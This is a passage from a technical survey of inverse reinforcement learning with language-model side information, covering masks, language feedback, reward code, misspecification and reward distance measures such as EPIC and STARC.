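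Two experts then guided a real Franka arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations, two for each combination of 50 preferences and 12 arrangements of the objects. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* mentions only 50 demonstrations, apparently an error for the number of preferences.

To measure regret, Hwang and colleagues took the trajectory that each learned reward scored highest in a fixed set and calculated how much true reward that choice lost. Masks from GPT-4o cut regret by 44.8% relative to the baseline, and perfect masks cut it by 59.4%, so GPT-4o's masks provided about three quarters of the possible benefit. Masked IRL's rewards also varied less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant components, but the method is trained for exactly this, so the lower regret is better evidence that the rewards improved.

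### What a mask leaves open

A mask allows every reward that depends only on the relevant parts of the state, including shaped versions of the true reward. In the original mug example, the reward is 10 for reaching the coaster and −4 for passing over the laptop. Suppose the mask excludes the person, and the potential is 10 above the laptop and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, shaping changes the rewards as follows.

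| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counter to laptop | −4 | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 |
| Laptop to coaster | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Far corner to coaster | 10 | 10 |

Under both rewards, going straight returns 5 and going around returns 8.1, so the demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards. The mask can't either, because neither reward changes when the person moves. Yet the shaped reward appears to encourage passing over the laptop. As in the earlier chain, changing γ exposes the difference. At γ = 0.5, going around still has the higher return under the original reward, but going straight has the higher return under the shaped one.

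The same holds for any potential that uses only relevant features, because the shaping term then uses only those features too. A potential based on the person's position would violate the mask. So a mask removes shaping that involves irrelevant features, but not shaping that uses only relevant ones.

Masked IRL mostly avoids this problem because its reward depends only on the current state. An arm that can move freely can choose between many next states, so almost any shaping would make the reward depend on the next state as well. A version that allowed rewards for transitions would lose this protection, however accurate its masks were.

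A mask also doesn't determine how to trade off relevant features against each other. In the experiments, every relevant feature had a weight of 1 or −1, so a perfect mask reduced the 242 preferences to two when one feature mattered and to 32 when all five did. But a real person might mind a mug near the laptop three times as much as a mug high above the table, and the learner could discover this only from the demonstrations.

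Finally, an irrelevant object can affect the reward indirectly. Suppose the person always stands at the left end of the table. A reward for keeping the hand on the left then has the same effect as a reward for staying near the person, but it doesn't use the person's coordinates, so the masking loss is zero. Moving the person between demonstrations would distinguish the two rewards. Hwang and colleagues varied the objects' positions, which probably helped the mask work.

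### Proposing features by contrast

Whereas Masked IRL removes state components from a fixed list, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with too few features and adds more. The robot plans the best trajectory under its current reward. GPT-4o compares this trajectory with the demonstration, names one feature that could explain the difference, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to calculate it. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits new weights, and the process repeats until the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

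In a simulated coffee-carrying task, Peng and colleagues scored trajectories from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When the person cared about the laptop, the method scored 0.93 after the laptop moved, compared with 0.61 for a language model that proposed both the features and their weights without seeing a demonstration. When the person cared about the distance to themselves, both methods scored 0.53. The simulations also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a real learner couldn't do.

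The method narrows the ambiguity by limiting the reward to a few features that a language model selects as meaningful. It can't tell which of several differences the demonstrator cared about. If the robot plans to carry a mug over the laptop and the demonstrator takes it around, past the person, the demonstrated path is both farther from the laptop and closer to the person. The language model will probably choose the laptop because most people worry about spills, but this prior about people in general would be wrong for someone who wanted the mug brought close. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the model's prior matches what the person wants.

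Demonstrations also don't show how a preference extends to objects that weren't present. A person who carries coffee around a laptop may want to protect laptops, electronics or anything valuable. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a general intention, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, by comparing demonstrations with other trajectories. When a new object appears, the model checks whether it plays the same role as a familiar one. The robot can then treat a phone like a laptop without changing the learned reward.

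In tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this improved the win rate over the next-best method by 7% in two simpler tasks and 20% in two harder ones. But the demonstrations can be interpreted at several levels of generality, and Amin and colleagues note that which one the model uses can vary unpredictably.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a correction from the person instead. When told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", its method, FLEX, adds a feature for the laptop, extends it to other electronics and removes an irrelevant feature for a bowl. It then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same kind of scale. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43.

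Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm, and rated FLEX significantly higher than both single-operation methods for understanding their intent. The researchers had given them the preference to teach, so the study tested how well people could communicate a preference, not whether FLEX could discover an unusual one. FLEX also discards information about weights, so it can learn from "Stay even further away from the laptop" that the laptop matters, but not that the current weight is too small.

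### Comments on what to change

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses language to learn about weights. The robot shows a person one trajectory, and the person says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". To interpret such comments, Yang and colleagues first train two encoders on pairs of trajectories, with sentences describing how the two trajectories differ. The encoders represent a trajectory as a vector φ and a comment as a vector ψ, so that φ + ψ represents the trajectory after the suggested change.

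The learner assumes that the person would prefer the changed trajectory, with probability

exp(r(φ + ψ)) / (exp(r(φ + ψ)) + exp(r(φ)))

It also assumes that the person prefers this change to any other they could have asked for, and uses the same formula to compare them. Suppose the person says "move farther from the laptop" when they could have said "move closer to me", and each change would increase the corresponding feature by 1.

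| Weights (laptop, person) | Probability that the change is an improvement | Probability that it beats moving closer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| (1, 1) | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.366 |

If the three candidates were equally likely beforehand, this comment makes (2, 0) about twice as likely as (1, 1) and 13 times as likely as (0, 2). Unlike a mask, the comment gives the direction of the preference and evidence about the relative size of the weights. But the reward scores whole trajectories, so comments don't determine how to divide the score between steps, which is what shaping changes.

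The comparison with other comments can mislead the learner. People tend to mention whatever would most improve the current trajectory, which depends on both the weights and how bad the trajectory is in each respect. If the mug is directly above the laptop but already fairly close to the person, someone who cares equally about both will mention the laptop. Because the encoders give all comments vectors of similar length, the learner may then give the laptop a higher weight.

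In a study where people taught a real robot to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, participants rated commenting on trajectories 23.9% higher on average than choosing between pairs of them, and commenting was 11.3% more time-efficient. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comment-based method by choosing which trajectory to show next. The robot picks one for which each candidate reward predicts a clear comment, but different candidates predict different comments. This raised participants' ratings by 8.31% compared with choosing trajectories at random. Each study had only 10 participants.

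Hirota and colleagues also found in simulation that, as the learner received more pairwise choices, it became better at predicting preferences between trajectories in general, but the trajectory it ranked highest became worse. A reward can therefore fit a person's choices better overall and still lead to worse behaviour.

### Reward functions written as code

Language models can also write the reward function itself. Many systems do this from a description of the task, without demonstrations. According to the survey *Weights or Skills* (2026), one of them, Eureka, wrote rewards that outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model infers the reward code from demonstrations, which makes the problem a form of IRL.

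The model first writes several short Python programs that should give high values to states from the expert's demonstrations and low values to states from random behaviour. An evolutionary search then improves them. In each round, the model receives a program and some states that the program scored incorrectly, then writes a new version, and the search keeps the best programs. In some experiments, an agent also trains on the best program, and its attempts are added to the examples of non-expert behaviour.

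Sapora and colleagues tested this in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent carries out tasks such as opening a door of a given colour. Eight demonstrations per task were enough to find programs that perfectly separated expert states from the others, including states held back for testing. An agent trained on one program for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a standard method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour, reached 31% even with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

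Perfect separation doesn't guarantee a good reward. In a new task that required opening a matching door, agents trained with the learned program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained with the true reward. The program may have been wrong in situations missing from the test data, or right but hard to learn from.

The learner had information beyond the demonstrations. Episodes in BabyAI end when the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues counted only the final state of each demonstration as a positive example. This choice built in the knowledge that the reward was for reaching a goal, and so ruled out rewards for how the expert got there.

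Writing the reward as code favours short rules about recognisable objects. This can exclude many of the strange rewards that a neural network might learn, but the preference comes from the language model. If all the demonstrations end with the agent beside an open red door, "the red door is open" and "the agent is beside an open door" may separate the data equally well, and the demonstrator hasn't said which they meant. A person can at least read the program and notice that it rewards the wrong thing.

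A reward written as code can still include shaping, which Sapora and colleagues sometimes add deliberately. When agents learn poorly from a program, the researchers ask the language model to rewrite it so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's trajectories. In a task that involves opening two doors, this greatly improved learning speed and the final result. But a reward that rises along expert trajectories isn't necessarily a potential-shaped version of the original, so the rewrite can change which behaviour is best. It also makes the code a less reliable guide to what the expert wanted, because some terms are there only to help the agent learn.

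## Guarding against wrong side information

Side information narrows the ambiguity set by ruling out rewards. If the information is wrong, it may rule out the true reward, and the demonstrations may not reveal the mistake. People add side information because several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so a wrong reward that remains will usually fit them too.

### Why more of the same data does not help

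Two sets of weights explained the recordings from the earlier rooms equally well: (2, 0), for someone who wants to avoid the laptop, and (0, 2), for someone who wants the mug brought close. Suppose a language model interprets a vague instruction as referring to the laptop, and such interpretations are correct with probability 0.8.

This is close to the 76.4% accuracy that Hwang and colleagues measured when GPT-5 clarified vague instructions. Their scoring was slightly generous, because GPT-5 could suggest several instructions (1.12 on average) and only one had to match.

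Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, 0.8/0.2 = 4, by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Each demonstration from the old rooms has probability 0.881 under both rewards, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 no matter how many of these demonstrations are added.

In the new room, one route is far from both the laptop and the person, and the other is near both. The first route has probability 0.881 if the person wants to avoid the laptop and 0.119 if they want the mug brought close, a ratio of about 7.4.

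| Evidence | Odds for "avoid the laptop" | Probability with a prior of 0.8 | Probability with a hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of demonstrations from the old rooms | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| One new demonstration, far from the laptop | 4 × 7.4 = 29.6 | 0.967 | 1 |
| One new demonstration, near the laptop | 4 / 7.4 = 0.54 | 0.351 | 1 |

A hard mask gives the second reward a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

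A wrong hard mask can still show up as a poor fit. Suppose the person wants the mug brought close, and the learner can change the laptop weight but can't use the person feature. The person takes the route far from the laptop 88.1% of the time in the old rooms and 11.9% of the time in the new one. With equal numbers of demonstrations from each, the best-fitting laptop weight is zero, which predicts 50% everywhere. The learner would conclude that the person doesn't care which way the mug goes, but its predictions would be off by 38.1 percentage points in both kinds of room.

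The prior also has to reflect how often the language model is right. If the learner used 0.99 rather than 0.8, it would need three contrary demonstrations instead of one before it favoured the other reward. Asking the same model ten times doesn't justify more confidence. Treating the answers as independent would raise the odds to about a million to one, even though the model may have made the same mistake every time.

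### Hard exclusion, soft penalty or prior

A soft penalty, like the masking loss of Hwang and colleagues, discourages dependence of the reward on the person feature but doesn't forbid it. With λ = 10, the penalty in this example is five times the size of the person weight. With only the old rooms, the learner still arrives at (2, 0), as it would with a hard mask, because the penalty breaks the tie.

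Suppose the true weights are (0, 2), and the learner receives equal numbers of demonstrations from the old and new rooms, in the expected proportions. The learned person weight stays at zero until there are seven of each. It reaches 1.13 with 20 of each and 1.78 with 100 of each.

This recovery depends on the likelihood loss being a sum over demonstrations, which grows with the data, while the masking loss is an average, which does not. If both losses were averages, more data would not change the balance between them, and with λ = 10 the person weight would stay at zero.

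A third route in the new room shows the drawback of each method. It stays far from the laptop and passes near the person. Its extra length reduces its value by 0.3, to 1.7 under either reward. The route far from both is worth 2 if the mask is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a prior of 0.8 that the mask is right, that route has an expected value of 1.6, so the robot takes the longer one.

| Use of the mask | Value if the mask is right | Value if the mask is wrong |
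|---|---|---|
| Hard exclusion | 2 | 0, and the learner can't recover the true reward |
| Soft penalty | 2 | 0 at first, but enough demonstrations from the new room can correct it |
| Prior of 0.8 | 1.7 at first, then 2 after one confirming demonstration | 1.7 |

The prior is better here because the longer route is a compromise with a small penalty. If that penalty were more than 0.4, the robot would do better to trust the language model, even at 80% accuracy. A prior also takes more computation because the learner must track several rewards. Hwang and colleagues leave explicit uncertainty about masks to future work. Until then, one could train a separate reward for each of the few most plausible masks and look for situations where these rewards conflict.

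Hard exclusion makes most sense for information that is almost certain, such as a direct statement that is hard to misread. A soft penalty is easier to train than a full distribution over rewards, but it protects against mistakes only if someone collects demonstrations that could reveal them.

### Correcting a wrong prior with preferences

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a reward that may be wrong and learn a correction from choices between pairs of trajectory segments. The starting reward can come from a person, from earlier IRL or from GPT-5. The learner keeps it fixed and trains a neural network to produce a residual, which it adds to the starting reward:

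r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The residual r′ takes the starting reward r₀ as an input, so it can learn that people prefer behaviour that r₀ scores low. In a simulated button-pressing task, the researchers reversed the sign of a hand-written reward. A robot trained on the reversed reward alone couldn't learn the task, but with the residual it reached a 100% success rate.

How the researchers corrected the reward also mattered. When they retrained the IRL reward network on preferences, success on this task levelled off at 20%. Success reached 100% when they instead kept the IRL reward fixed and added a residual to it.

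The prior also protected the learner from mistaken preferences. When 10% of the preferences were wrong, the learner with a GPT-5 prior succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 16% for a standard method without a prior. With 15% wrong, the rates were 48.7% and 2.3%. But in a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the GPT-5 prior led to slower learning than a simple reward for staying upright. The researchers also kept the best of five rewards that GPT-5 wrote, so a single attempt might do worse.

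These experiments measured task success, not whether the final reward was right. The learner could recover because the preferences were between trajectories from the robot's own attempts, which kept producing new situations. This took a lot of feedback, with a standard budget of 5,000 preferences for the manipulation tasks. In most experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences.

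### Faulty specifications

A temporal-logic specification can be wrong in several ways, and demonstrations expose only some of them.

**Infeasible specifications.** Suppose someone closes the safe route from the fork. The short route satisfies "¬gravel U goal" with probability 0.81, so no policy can meet a requirement of 0.9. Computing the highest probability that any policy achieves would reveal this before learning begins. A learner with slack variables will return a policy anyway, so the slack remaining at the end is worth checking. Here it would be at least 0.09.

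**Specifications that are too weak.** The formula G ¬gravel allows a robot to park on the road forever. Good demonstrations satisfy this formula, so checking it against them won't reveal that it omits the goal. A better test is to plan with the formula alone and watch what the robot does, as when the agent in the maze avoided traps by mostly standing still. The earlier comparison with chance can also reveal a weak formula.

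A robot can satisfy a formula in unintended ways. For example, "¬gravel U goal" doesn't restrict what the robot does after it reaches the goal, so the robot could touch the edge of the goal area and then cross gravel. Similarly, if a camera sometimes labels gravel as road, a planner that relies on those labels may favour the mislabelled patches. The robot's own records would show full compliance in both cases, so someone has to check its trajectories against other evidence, such as a second sensor or a person's judgement.

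Demonstrations that violate a formula suggest that it is too strict. Suppose the learner assumes that each demonstration satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. At least one violation in ten demonstrations would then be unsurprising, with a probability of 65%, but the probability of four or more would be only 1.3%. The formula may be wrong, but the demonstrator may also have been careless or a sensor may have failed. The ground robot's demonstrations often crossed gravel, and in that case the researchers intended the formula to override the demonstrations.

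An absence of violations is weak evidence for the formula if there was no gravel near any demonstrated route.

### When the person had fewer options than the learner assumes

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the alternatives the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet would infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

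The same mistake can affect a language model's interpretation of a demonstration. GPT-5 clarified instructions by comparing each demonstration with the shortest path. If the demonstrator couldn't take that path, perhaps because a cable was in the way, GPT-5 might attribute the detour to a preference.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this problem in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of options, and the learner interpreted that demonstration as a choice from a different set. The regret in the table is the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

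| Was the best option open to the person? | Options the learner assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real options, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real options, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real options, plus others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour. But in the last row, regret reached 24.7 in one case. The worst errors occur when the person picks the least bad of several bad options, but the learner assumes that all the alternatives were better. In one example, the person's route was the longest in the learner's set and crossed the most lava, so the learner concluded that the person liked long routes and lava.

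Swapping the real and assumed sets of options turns the case in the first row into the case in the second, and vice versa. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret over such swaps is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set.

They suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the worst case less likely. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too many options. The fourth row also shows a loss when the learner includes everything the person considered but adds a better option the person didn't have. Asking the person whether they noticed the alternative or could have taken it would address the problem directly.

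A wrong assumption is easy to detect when the person chooses something that the learner thought was impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then switch to a safe default policy. This response would also suit a demonstration that violates a formula the demonstrator was assumed to always obey.

### Errors in the behavioural model

The behavioural model determines how much a demonstration counts. In the new room, one contrary demonstration lowered the probability of "avoid the laptop" from 0.8 to 0.351. If the person chooses at random 30% of the time, the probability should fall only to 0.549, and the robot should still favour the language model's answer.

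Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. The learner assumes a behavioural model f, but the demonstrator really follows g. The learner therefore finds a reward R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R)

where R is the true reward. The error is harmless if R′ and R always have the same ranking of policies or, by a weaker standard, the same optimal policies.

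| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong value of β | Any error, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong value of α | A wrong value of α, and others with no simple description |
| Optimality | None | None |

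A wrong β or α is harmless because it only rescales the learned reward, but other errors can change the ranking. Suppose a demonstrator choosing among the three routes worth 8, 5 and 1 takes the best one 70% of the time, the middle one 10% and, out of habit, the worst one 20%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best route but ranks the worst above the middle one.

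Confusing the maximum causal entropy model with Boltzmann rationality can change even which policy the learner infers is best. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the episode, while another earns nothing and leads to a junction with four exits, all worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model values going to the junction at 0.9 × log 4, or about 1.25, because it leaves more options open. The expert therefore goes there 56% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the junction is better, although the true reward favours the other action.

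The optimality model makes no allowance for errors because it assumes that every action is one of the best available. In the mug example, the laptop penalty p and person bonus b are unknown. Under this model, a demonstrator who goes straight on one trip in ten seems to find both routes equally good. The learner therefore infers that p + b is 0.9, whereas a noisy model would give 3.1.

All three models fail if the learner has the wrong dynamics or discount factor. Suppose the mug's demonstrator has γ = 0.9 and goes around in 40% of trips, so p + b is about 0.5 and going straight is better by 0.4. A learner that assumes γ = 0.5 infers that p + b is 2.1. This reward predicts the recorded trips perfectly at γ = 0.5, so the learner can't detect the error from the recordings. But at the correct γ of 0.9, the inferred reward makes going around better by 1.2.

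### How much a small error matters

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics would lead to a similar ranking of policies. They then tested this with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even very mild errors can make the learned reward very inaccurate. However small the error in the dynamics or discount factor, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

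Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Suppose the reward for action A is 0.001 higher than the reward for action B. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses A 50.025% of the time. If A's reward were 0.001 lower than B's, they would choose A 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in measuring these frequencies could therefore reverse the learned reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice, and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size.

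Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. They also criticise measuring error by the straight-line distance between rewards, which has the flaws that STARC avoids.

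Side information can help with the first objection by leaving only one reward that fits. It could then make the inference less sensitive to errors in the behavioural model, but only if the information is correct.

### Demonstrators with human-like biases

The theorems describe what can go wrong, but not how often. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. They produced the biases by changing one part of the equation an optimal agent uses to calculate values, then tested how well a learner could infer the reward from the resulting behaviour.

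A learner that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could end up with less accurate beliefs than it had before seeing the demonstrations. In one grid world, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was beyond their planning horizon. The learner inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. Learners given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Learners could do better even with the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor for someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead. This is consistent with the theorems about discount factors, because those concern guarantees for every possible reward, while Chan and colleagues measured average accuracy over a limited set of rewards.

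Biases can also make behaviour more informative if the learner models them correctly. In a driving simulation, people who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so the learner gained almost no information. People who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. Their worse driving gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

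## Checking and comparing how much the ambiguity shrank

Side information has worked if fewer rewards fit afterwards and the true reward is still one of them. Researchers rarely measure the remaining set. They usually score the single reward their algorithm returned, and a wrong reward can score well if the test leaves out the situations where it fails.

### Two wrong rewards under six measures

Suppose someone cares mainly about keeping the mug away from the laptop and slightly about having it brought close to them, so their true weights on the laptop and person features are (1.5, 0.5). One learner returns reward A, with weights (1.2, 0.8), and another returns reward B, with weights (0.5, 1.5). In the old rooms, the robot chooses between a route with features (1, 1) and one with (0, 0). In the new room, it chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

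| Measure | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demonstrated route in the old rooms | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| True return of the robot's choice in the old rooms | 2 | 2 |
| Does that choice obey the rule "stay away from the laptop"? | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs ranked correctly among all four kinds of route | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Regret in the new room | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from the true weights | 0.13 | 0.45 |

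The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights after scaling each to length 1.

No test in the old rooms can distinguish A from B. The one pair B ranks wrongly is the choice in the new room, so a robot using B would choose the wrong route there every time, despite its 83% win rate. A ranks all six pairs correctly but still has the trade-off wrong. If a new route stayed near the person for twice as long, with features (0, 2), A would value it above the route far from the laptop, at 1.6 against 1.2, when its true value is lower, at 1 against 1.5.

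### What tests of behaviour can miss

The likelihood of held-out demonstrations shows whether the learner has overfitted its training recordings, but it can't separate rewards that predict the same behaviour in the held-out scenes. If the held-out set is a random tenth of the recordings from the old rooms, it will have the same gap in coverage as the rest.

Another common test is to train a new policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method and shows that it can accept a wrong reward or reject a correct one. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learner ranks A first, C second and B last. The robot goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state. A correct reward can fail the test if the training algorithm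 fails to optimise it.

A high return can even be a warning sign. Cho and colleagues measured task reward on a scale where the expert scores 1, and some baselines scored above 1 because they ignored the rule the expert followed.

A robot can also follow a rule by achieving very little. In the wiping task from the same study, one baseline broke the rule in only 21% of training trajectories, but it earned little task reward and often got stuck at the start on new surfaces. The probability of satisfying a specification should therefore be reported with a measure of task success. That probability is also weak evidence about the reward if the learner enforced the specification during training.

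Win rates depend on which pairs the researchers choose. Hwang and colleagues sampled pairs from trajectories they had made by randomly perturbing shortest paths. Many random pairs are easy to rank, whereas a robot looking for the best trajectory has to compare good ones. Regret after optimisation directly tests which trajectory is selected, but Hwang and colleagues selected from a fixed set, so a reward function that scores some strange movement outside the set too highly would incur no regret for that error.

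A learned reward can also produce good behaviour when the demonstrations give little information about one of its features. When simulated demonstrators neglected the cup's height above the table, Merker and colleagues found that the learned reward scored well even before any targeted demonstrations. They explain that trajectories chosen for the other three features can happen to be good on height too.

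To measure how sensitive a reward is to irrelevant changes, Hwang and colleagues added noise to parts of the state that shouldn't matter and recorded how much the reward varied. A reward of zero everywhere would get a perfect score, and dividing any reward by 10 would cut its variance to a hundredth. The measure is useful for checking a mask once the rewards are on the same scale and another test has shown that they respond to the parts of the state that do matter.

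### Comparing rewards directly with EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare two rewards without training a policy. EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′), and the formula subtracts the latter, so the two changes cancel. The terms containing Φ(s′) cancel in the same way.

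EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

Gleave and colleagues compared two example rewards in a grid of nine squares. Both have the same best policy when every move succeeds, so they would look equivalent in a rollout there, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to walk further from a "cliff" with a penalty of 4.

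A larger experiment used a simulated maze in which an agent has to get around a wall. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data, trained new policies on them, and repeated the training after moving the wall. They also wrote a deceptive reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
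|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Almost 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward together. In the original maze, these policies performed almost as well as an expert, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. So good imitation was no evidence of a good reward, even in the same maze. The table also shows that training affected the results, since with the wall moved, the policy trained on the true reward did worse than the one trained on preferences.

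EPIC can miss differences between rewards on transitions that are missing from the sample. With transitions from random exploration, Mirage's distance was 0.017, the lowest of any reward except the true one. With transitions from an expert, it was 0.00005. Neither policy visited the distant spot often, but a mixture of the two did, and it gave the distance of 0.397 in the table.

A small distance also gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem to. Gleave and colleagues prove that

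regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward in the sample. K is large if the optimal policies make some transitions much more often than the sample contains them. If γ is 0.9 and K is 1, a distance of 0.057 guarantees only that regret is below 9.1‖R‖. Earning ‖R‖ at every step would give a total of 10‖R‖, so the bound rules out very little.

### Choosing a reward distance

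EPIC doesn't account for the dynamics, so it also compares rewards on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions because the learner never trained on them. It proposes a distance called DARD, which compares rewards on more realistic transitions.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination. An agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. The paper proposes a distance, SRRD, that handles missing transitions better than earlier distances. In the paper's tests, rewards inferred from the same agent were closer together under SRRD than under earlier distances, and rewards from different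 agents were further apart.

The STARC distances also use the dynamics of a particular environment to remove successor redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. The correlation also depended on how a reward's size was measured, and one unusual combination reduced it to 0.052 for an EPIC-style distance.

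STARC is harder to use in large environments because it needs a value function. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues say it takes little computation, whereas Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that estimating the value function can take about as much computation as training a policy. Estimates can also be inaccurate. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of it. The distance should have been 0, but they estimated 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, so the ranking was correct despite the errors.

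On the STARC scale from 0 to 1, an unrelated reward should score about 0.71, as with EPIC, because that is half the straight-line distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The random reward's distance of 1.38 out of 2, or 0.69 on this scale, is consistent with that. A distance of 0.6 is therefore only a little better than chance. This differs from Skalse and Abate's statement that almost all pairs of rewards lie close to 0.5.

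For a robot that will stay in one known environment, STARC is the better choice, because EPIC can give a large distance between rewards that differ only by harmless redistribution. If the dynamics may change, that difference can matter, so one could use EPIC or compute STARC separately for each environment where the robot might work.

All of these distances need a reference reward, and nobody has a person's true reward written down. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a proxy reward once to a large set of human data. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward, but the 0.05 bound is hard to establish.

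### Measuring what remains

The spread of the distribution that Bayesian IRL produces is a more direct measure of ambiguity, although averaging it across weights can mislead. Suppose the laptop and person weights start with independent normal priors, each with a standard deviation of 2. Unlimited recordings from the old rooms would determine their sum, but the standard deviation of their difference would stay at 2.8. The average variance of the two weights would halve, yet predictions for the new room would be no better, because they depend only on the difference. It is more useful to measure how often rewards drawn from the distribution imply different actions for the robot in a scene that matters.

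A narrow distribution shows low uncertainty, but the inferred reward may still be wrong. For example, a hard mask on the wrong feature would concentrate the distribution tightly around an incorrect reward.

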